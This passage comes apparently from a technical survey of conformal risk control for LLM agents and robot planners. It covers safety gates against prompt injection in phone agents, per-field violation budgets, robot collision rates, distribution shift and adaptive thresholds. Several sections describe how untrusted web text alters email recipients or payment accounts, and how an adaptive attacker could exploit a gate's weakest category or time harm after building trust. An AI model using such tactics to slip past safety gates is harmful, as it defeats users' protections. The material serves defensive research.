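| Qwen2.5, 10% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3, 5% | 3.4% | 15.4% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3, 10% | 4.4% | 22.5% | 8.5% |

Calibrating on steps kept the per-step harm rate well within budget, but in three of the four rows it left as many harmful episodes as having no gate. The comparison is imperfect because the gate calibrated on steps received only the current proposal, while the one calibrated on the ledger also received some earlier records. It also doesn't test CORA, which uses a different scorer and counts harm over all proposed steps.

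The last column comes from a control version that gave the scorer randomly chosen earlier records, as many as G-CARB would have selected. At a 5% budget, G-CARB had the same harm rates to the precision reported. Compared with giving the scorer the full history, G-CARB stopped Qwen2.5 in about 16 fewer episodes out of 100 and let it finish about ten more tasks. Random selection did about as well, so these gains came from giving the scorer fewer records, not from choosing connected ones. The scorer raises its estimate for any private record it is given, even an unrelated one, so removing records at random also lowers the estimate.

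Connections did matter in episodes built to test them. Every gate stopped all the leaks, but G-CARB stopped none of the harmless episodes that resembled leaks. A gate given the full history stopped a third of those harmless episodes, and one given random records stopped two thirds.

Limiting harm per episode meant that agents finished far fewer tasks on AgentDojo. Qwen2.5 finished 43.6% of its tasks without a gate, but only about 17% with G-CARB or random records at a 5% budget. Qwen3 finished almost none at that budget, because the gate stopped 99% of its episodes. The guarantee covers only events that the ledger detects. Nobody has checked the ledger against human judgements, and it may miss a leak if the agent paraphrases the private text.

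### Averages over the parts of an action

A single action can also contain parts with very different risks. It may be fine for a web page to influence the body of an email, but not to change the recipient against the user's wishes. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, count each field of an action as a case and group the fields by role. Email recipients and payment accounts, for example, have the role "target". A violation is a field that untrusted text has changed against the user's intent.

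If a role makes up a share p of all fields, an overall budget α allows a violation rate of up to α/p in that role, because all the violations could fall there. Target fields made up about 12% of the fields in the data, so an overall budget of 1% allows violations in up to about 8% of targets.

In one split of the AgentDojo data, a gate with an overall budget of 10% let through violations in 10.5% of GPT-4o's target fields. In another analysis, the average over 20 splits was 5.0%. On a different benchmark, InjecAgent, the overall violation rate was 2.9%, but the gate let through every target field that an attacker had tried to change. Calibrating each role separately kept the rate for targets at zero in all three tests.

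Even a separate rate for targets depends on how often someone tries to tamper with them:

violation rate over all targets = share of targets under attack × violation rate among those under attack.

In the AgentDojo data, 85% to 94% of target fields were under attack, so the two violation rates were almost equal. In ordinary use, only 1% might be under attack. A gate could then let every attack on a target succeed and still meet a 1% budget over all targets. Rahman and colleagues note that a builder can avoid this by calibrating only on fields under attack, which gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

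Separate calibration needs enough examples of each role. Each model's calibration data had at least 145 target fields, enough for a 1% budget, but at most 22 credential fields, such as passwords. With 22 examples, the smallest possible budget is 1/23, or about 4.3%. Rahman and colleagues therefore combined credentials with targets and commands. This gives a guarantee for the combined group but not for credentials alone. If credentials made up 3% of the group, a 1% budget would allow violations in up to a third of them.

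Their gate also blocked a lot of legitimate work. Averaged over six models, agents completed 35.1% of tasks without a gate, 27.4% with the overall budget and 9.9% with separate budgets for each role. Attacks succeeded in 39.7%, 6.0% and 0% of attacked episodes, respectively. With separate budgets, replacing suspicious values with trusted ones instead of rejecting the action raised completion to 25.2%. These figures come from replays of recorded episodes by older models such as GPT-4o, so the agents could not try another approach after the gate intervened.

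A budget set per field can allow a higher error rate per episode. If an agent makes 20 payments in an episode and each names one account, a 1% budget for target fields allows a wrong account in up to 20% of episodes.

### Failures per hour

Safety standards for industrial robots count dangerous failures per hour of operation. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) converts conformal miss rates into this unit for a robot arm that works near a person. Cameras track 13 of the person's joints, and a model predicts where each will be at ten moments over the next 0.4 seconds. Calibration gives each prediction a sphere that should contain the joint. The robot continues only if it can stop completely without touching any space the person might occupy, according to the spheres.

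The robot repeats this check every four milliseconds, or 900,000 times an hour. The conversion is

dangerous failures per hour = 900,000 × P(F) × P(D, given F),

where F means that at least one joint is outside its sphere, and D means that the robot touches the person after the check judged its path safe.

A single joint was outside its sphere in only 0.016% of predictions. But each check relies on 130 spheres, and at least one of them missed its joint in 1.3% of checks. This is lower than the sum of the 130 separate miss rates, about 2.1%, because some checks had more than one miss. At 900,000 checks an hour, about 11,700 include a miss. Nearly all of these are harmless, because the person is usually far from the arm or the joint is only slightly outside its sphere.

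To estimate how often a failed prediction leads to contact, Thumm and colleagues simulated the failed predictions with the person placed at random positions around the robot. Four of 265 billion placements led to a dangerous failure. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 1.8 dangerous failures in ten million hours. Allowing for sampling error, they are 99.999% confident that the rate is at most 9.5 in ten million hours.

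This rate is just below one per million hours, the limit for the safety level that such robots commonly have to meet. The failure rate alone would not qualify the control system, because the standard has other requirements for it and it has no backup hardware. The rate assumes the person spends only 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's path. If the person were always there and the risk rose in proportion, the rate would be about 26 times as high.

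By the same conversion, a 1% budget can be lenient for an agent that acts often. With CORA, the phone agent took about 21 seconds per step, or about 168 steps an hour, so a budget of 1% of proposed actions allows up to 1.7 harmful actions per hour of continuous use. Limiting harmful actions to one per million hours by conformal risk control alone would take about 168 million labelled steps, even if no harmful action was executed in any of them. Thumm and colleagues needed far less recorded data because they could simulate whether a robot arm would hit someone. It would be much harder to simulate whether a phone's owner would regret a payment or a message.

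## When deployment no longer resembles the calibration data

The guarantee holds only while new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, whether a builder counts harm per action, per episode or per hour. A robot that works for years will meet many changes that break this assumption.

| Change | Example | What no longer matches |
|---|---|---|
| New home or app | The robot moves from a family kitchen to a restaurant | The scenes and requests |
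| New user | The new owner keeps drinks in the middle drawer | What people mean by a request |
| Updated language model | The provider replaces the model | The options and their confidences |
| Revised prompt | The builder adds a warning about heat | The options and their confidences |
| The planner's own behaviour | The owner tires of questions and gives more detailed instructions | Later requests, which now depend on the threshold |

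A new model or prompt is the easiest change to handle, because the builder can reuse the old scenarios. The builder runs the new model on the same 400 scenes and instructions, marks the correct option on each new list, and computes a new threshold. Keeping the old threshold can ruin coverage. If the builder replaced the sharp model from the earlier comparison with the blurred one and kept the threshold of 0.62, almost no correct option would pass, but the robot would still ask for help. An overconfident replacement is more dangerous, because it may give a wrong option 95% and leave only that option in the set, so the robot acts on it without asking. If a provider updates its model without notice, the builder won't know that the threshold is out of date.

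The last row of the table is harder to handle because calibrating on whole episodes accounts for dependence between the steps of one task, but not for the effect of one task on later tasks.

### When hazardous requests become more common

Suppose a robot covers 92% of ordinary requests and 52% of hazardous ones. Both coverage rates stay fixed, but the share of hazardous requests rises from 5% to 30% because the household starts cooking more.

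Coverage before: 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.52 = 90%
Coverage after: 0.70 × 0.92 + 0.30 × 0.52 = 80%

With the same model and threshold, misses in 1,000 requests double from 100 to 200, and misses on hazardous requests rise from 24 to 144.

A builder who calibrated each group separately has nothing to fix, since each group keeps its own coverage in any mix. With a single threshold, the builder can restore overall coverage by weighting the calibration scenarios, a method introduced by Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. The weight of an input x is

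w(x) = frequency of x now / frequency of x in calibration.

Here hazardous scenarios have a weight of 0.30/0.05 = 6, and ordinary ones a weight of 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. When a new request x arrives, calibration scenario i counts for a share

pᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)).

The threshold is the smallest score such that the scenarios scoring at or below it have shares totaling at least 1−ε. The new request's true score is unknown, so the method assigns its share, w(x) divided by the same total, to an infinite score. If no frequencies have changed, every share is 1/(n+1) and the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction.

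With 400 scenarios, 20 of them hazardous, the weights add up to 400. A new hazardous request then has a share of 6/406, or about 1.5%. This is fine with a 90% target, but with a 99% target the threshold would be infinite and the robot would ask about every hazardous request.

Weighting also makes the calibration set less informative, because a few scenarios now count for a lot. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of scenarios is

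(w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ))² / (w(X₁)² + … + w(Xₙ)²).

In this example it gives about 173 instead of 400, so coverage depends more on which scenarios happened to be in the calibration set.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with a 90% target and 5,000 random splits. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 90.2% of test cases from the same distribution but only 82.2% after a deliberate shift. Weighting with the true frequency ratio raised coverage to 90.8%, although coverage varied more from split to split.

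A robot builder wouldn't know the true ratio but could estimate it from requests in the new kitchen, which are easy to collect because they don't need labels. The guarantee then depends on how accurate the estimate is. Weighting also assumes that people still mean the same things by the same requests, so it can't help with an owner who keeps drinks in a different drawer. It can't help with aerosols either if they never came up in the old kitchen, because the ratio would be infinite and there would be no scenarios to weight.

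A builder can avoid estimating the ratio by assuming a limit on how far the new distribution is from the old one. If no event's probability changes by more than d, coverage at a fixed threshold falls by at most d. The rise in hazardous requests changes some probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points, so coverage is guaranteed to be only at least 65%, although the actual coverage is 80%. To guarantee 90% under every possible shift of that size, the robot would have to keep every option.

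*Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (2023) suggests a robust method of this kind for language-model planners but doesn't implement it. Its completion theorem assumes independent draws from one distribution. *When Environments Shift* (2026) combines robust conformal prediction with synthetic data from a generative model that imitates the new environment. In simulation, its motion planner had reliable coverage in both familiar and new environments.

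### Adjusting the threshold during use

The robot can also learn from its mistakes as it works. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep the target miss rate ε fixed but calibrate at a working rate εₜ that changes after each case:

εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + γ(ε − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the set lacked the correct option and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the working rate, which makes the next set larger. A success raises it slightly. The step size γ controls how fast the robot reacts, and the authors used 0.005. In forecasts of stock-price volatility, a fixed working rate led to poor coverage of Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one stayed near the 90% target.

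The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about where the cases come from. After T cases, the observed miss rate differs from ε by at most

(max(ε₁, 1−ε₁) + γ) / (γT).

With ε₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 181/T. A robot that does 20 tasks a day would need about two and a half years before the formula guaranteed a miss rate within one percentage point of the target. The same proof gives a tighter limit on misses beyond the number the target rate allows, which is at most (ε₁ + γ)/γ, or 21. These excess misses can all come at the start, and in the worst case the robot misses 23 times in a row before its working rate falls below zero and it keeps every option.

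The rule also needs to know after every task whether the set contained the correct option. A robot finds this out when it asks, but when it acts alone the owner may say nothing. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, adapt the approach to occasional feedback. They adjust the threshold q directly, and only when feedback arrives:

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + (γₜ/pₜ)(errₜ − ε),

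where pₜ is the probability of feedback. If the owner comments on one task in ten, each comment counts ten times as much. The builder has to know pₜ, and it must not depend on whether the robot was right. An owner who comments only on mistakes would make the robot too cautious, while one who overlooks mistakes would make it too bold.

In one simulation, a robot learned from an expert where to put a cup, and the expert then changed the location. With this method, the expert's share of the work rose immediately from about 20% to about 60%, and the miss rate peaked at about 40% before falling to 20%. With an older method based on disagreement between several models, the miss rate reached 100% and then settled at 40%. When only the robot's starting position changed, the two methods did about equally well. Zhao and colleagues also tested a real robot arm wiping a whiteboard. After the expert switched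 from straight strokes to zigzags, the robot began asking for help about halfway through the task. They acknowledge that the coverage guarantee applies over the long run, but robots work for a limited time.

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the same idea to harm instead of coverage. Let λ be a setting that makes the robot bolder as it rises (the opposite of λ in conformal risk control), and let ℓₜ be the loss from task t, between 0 and 1. The update is

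λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(α − ℓₜ),

where η is the step size. The theorem assumes that some setting λ_safe is "eventually safe", meaning that if the robot stays at or below it for K tasks, its average loss over those tasks is within the risk budget α. The average loss over the first t tasks is then at most

α + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t.

Suppose a kitchen robot acts when its confidence is above 1−λ, so it always asks when λ = 0. If asking prevents all harm, λ_safe is 0 and K is 1. With α = 1%, η = 0.05 and λ starting at 0.5, the bound allows 11 harmful actions on top of the 1%.

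| Tasks | Most harmful actions allowed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 21 | 2.1% |
| 10,000 | 111 | 1.1% |

A builder can avoid most of the early harm by starting at λ = 0, which reduces the extra allowance from 11 harmful actions to one. The robot then needs 1,000 harmless tasks to reach λ = 0.5. But λ keeps rising after every harmless task, so the robot takes more and more risk until it does something harmful. The builder can prevent this by capping λ, and the upper bound still holds.

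This kind of guarantee suits errors that later successes can offset, but it suits collisions less well. In a simulated factory, the method adjusted the speed of a conveyor belt so that a robot failed to grasp at most 5% of items. In another simulation, a robot crossed a busy area among pedestrians from a recorded video, and the loss was meant to keep its average distance from the nearest person above two metres. At the three highest step sizes, the robot crossed in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. At a lower step size, it hit someone even though its average distance was 3.3 metres.

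### Limiting how far a new planner departs from a safe one

When the builder replaces the planner, part of the shift is known exactly, because the builder can compute how likely the old and new planners are to take each action. Prinster and colleagues use this in conformal policy control. A policy here is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The builder has a safe policy whose expected harm is already within the budget, and a new policy that may work better but might be dangerous. The method gives each action a probability proportional to

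min(new probability, β × safe probability).

A small β keeps the robot close to the safe policy, and a large β lets it follow the new one. Suppose someone says "put the bowl in the microwave", and the two policies have the probabilities in the first and last rows below.

| β | Ask | Heat the plastic bowl | Heat the metal bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (safe policy) | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 27% | 7% |
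| 2 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 10 (new policy) | 20% | 60% | 20% |

With β = 2, the formula gives 0.20, 0.16 and 0.04, which add up to 0.40. Dividing by 0.40 gives the probabilities in the third row.

To choose β, the program reuses the safe policy's record. It weights each past case by the probability of its action under the mixed policy divided by the probability under the safe policy. At β = 2, a past case in which the robot heated the metal bowl has a weight of 10/2 = 5, while one in which it asked has a weight of 50/90, or about 0.56. The program turns these weights into shares, reserves a share for the new case and assigns that case the worst possible loss, B. It then raises β from its smallest value and stops before the weighted average loss first exceeds α.

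The expected loss is then at most

α + max(α, B−α) × s,

where s measures how much β changes, in relative terms, when one calibration case replaces another. With α = 5%, B = 1 and s = 2%, the limit is 6.9%. The theorem assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute over many rounds, so the program approximates them. It also assumes that the requests themselves don't change. The method therefore deals with a new planner in an old kitchen, but not with a new kitchen.

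The safe policy must also have some chance of taking every action the new policy might take. A robot that always asks is safe, but its record contains no evidence about acting alone. The mixed policy would then always ask too, because the safe policy's probability of acting alone is zero, and multiplying it by β leaves it at zero.

None of the experiments involved a robot planner. In one, a learning program chose which data points to collect from three datasets, one of them about the movements of a robot arm. Some points violated an artificial constraint, and the method kept the violation rate at the 20% limit while the program's predictions improved. In another, a small language model designed sequences of 32 symbols as a stand-in for designing proteins. Over 80% of its designs were soon invalid without control, but the method kept the rate of invalid designs close to the chosen limit. Limits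 above 60% also led to slightly better designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A 60% limit is tolerable there because an invalid design wastes only one test, but a kitchen robot would need a far stricter limit.

A third experiment tested the underlying calibration method without changing the policy. The method removed doubtful claims from GPT-3.5's answers to medical questions. It kept the share of false claims within each limit and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

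### What planners did under shift

Liang and colleagues tested KnowNo on three sets of kitchen scenarios that differed from its calibration data. The first had 200 clear instructions, the second had 200 ambiguous ones, and the third had 100 scenarios with new objects and instructions. The coverage target was 85%.

| Test scenarios | Coverage, GPT-4 Turbo | Help rate, GPT-4 Turbo | Coverage, GPT-3.5 | Help rate, GPT-3.5 |
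|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as calibration | 83.0% | 72.0% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| All clear | 95.0% | 36.5% | 90.5% | 67.0% |
| All ambiguous | 93.5% | 85.5% | 84.5% | 86.5% |
| New objects and instructions | 85.0% | 61.0% | 80.0% | 86.0% |

Coverage held up fairly well, but it's hard to say why. The original scenarios include both clear and ambiguous instructions, so if the first two shifted sets differed only in ambiguity, GPT-4 Turbo's coverage on the original scenarios should have been between 93.5% and 95%. It was 83%, so the shifted sets were probably easier in other ways. The set with new objects is too small to detect a modest loss of coverage, since GPT-3.5's 80% there is compatible with a true rate from about 71% to 87%.

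Uncalibrated introspective planning with GPT-4 Turbo did better on new objects, but its coverage fell from 99.5% on the original scenarios to 92%. Liang and colleagues report no results for the calibrated version on the shifted sets.

*CoFineLLM* moved its planner from a grid of keys, balls and boxes to a smaller grid of traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars without changing the threshold. The coverage target was 95%. Across 80 new scenarios, coverage was 98.1% for CoFineLLM and 95.1% for the model with ordinary training, compared with 98.7% for both on familiar scenarios. The ordinary model's miss rate therefore nearly quadrupled, from 1.3% to 4.9%, and it still met the target only because its earlier coverage had been well above 95%.

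All these rates are empirical. The coverage theorem applies to the first row of the KnowNo table and to *CoFineLLM*'s familiar grid, but not to the shifted scenarios, where different new objects could have given much worse results. For example, Feliren and colleagues' navigation agents mostly fell short of their targets for whole routes in new buildings.

### When the world reacts

If the shift is fixed, as when a robot moves to a new kitchen, the builder can set a new threshold that will work there once they have enough data from it. Recalibration is not a lasting fix against an opponent who adapts to the threshold, because each new threshold leads to new attacks.

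Suppose a phone agent's safety gate lets through 1% of one kind of harmful action and 40% of another. If 5% of attacks attempt the second kind, about 3% of all attacks succeed. An attacker who notices the difference will attempt only the second kind, and 40% of those attacks will succeed. The builder can recalibrate on these attacks, but the attacker can then look for a third kind.

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) discusses a form of feedback in which new inputs depend on earlier data, but suitable weights still give valid coverage. To compute the weights, the builder has to know how the earlier data affect the new inputs. This is possible when the builder's own program chooses the inputs, but not when an attacker chooses them, because the attacker won't reveal how.

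The bound from Lekeufack and colleagues holds even against an opponent who knows the threshold, as long as the robot has a safe setting to fall back on. But the opponent can choose when to cause the harm that the budget allows. If every harmful action counts as a loss of 1, an opponent can behave well for 1,000 tasks while λ rises, then strike when the owner makes a large payment. Constant attacks can instead push the robot into asking about everything. The pedestrian test doesn't show how the method copes with such reactions, because people in a recorded video can't respond to the robot. *When Environments Shift* also doesn't address shifts caused by other agents' reactions, leaving them for future work.

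The bound can fail after serious harm, even without an opponent. It relies on later harmless tasks to make up for early harm, but after a fire there may be no later tasks. After a password leaks, losses may continue for weeks even if the agent asks about everything from then on. No setting is then eventually safe, so the theorem doesn't apply.

### How soon monitoring finds a change

Prinster and colleagues recommend conformal martingales for detecting shifts in the requests a system receives. These work like a series of bets against the assumption that nothing has changed. A simple version for the robot with 90% coverage starts with one unit, doubles it after every miss and multiplies it by 8/9 after every success. If the miss rate is still 10%, the expected value stays at one and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, so 20 is a reasonable threshold for an alarm.

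If coverage falls to 80%, as in the example with hazardous requests, the alarm comes after about 75 tasks on average, and the robot has missed the correct option in about 15 of them. These figures assume the robot finds out the correct option after every task. If it finds out after only one task in ten, the alarm takes about 750 tasks, or more than five weeks at 20 tasks a day.

Monitoring the requests themselves detects a change much faster. A similar bet on the share of hazardous requests would detect the rise from 5% to 30% after about a dozen requests. It multiplies the money by 6 after a hazardous request and by 0.74 after an ordinary one. It needs no labels, only a way to recognise hazardous requests. But it wouldn't detect a change in what a request means, such as when a new owner says "the drawer" as often as the last one but means a different drawer.

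Rare harm takes longest to detect. Suppose the rate of harmful actions rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The corresponding bet multiplies the money by ten after each harmful action, so one isn't enough to set off the alarm. At the new rate, the second harmful action comes after 2,000 tasks on average, or 100 days.
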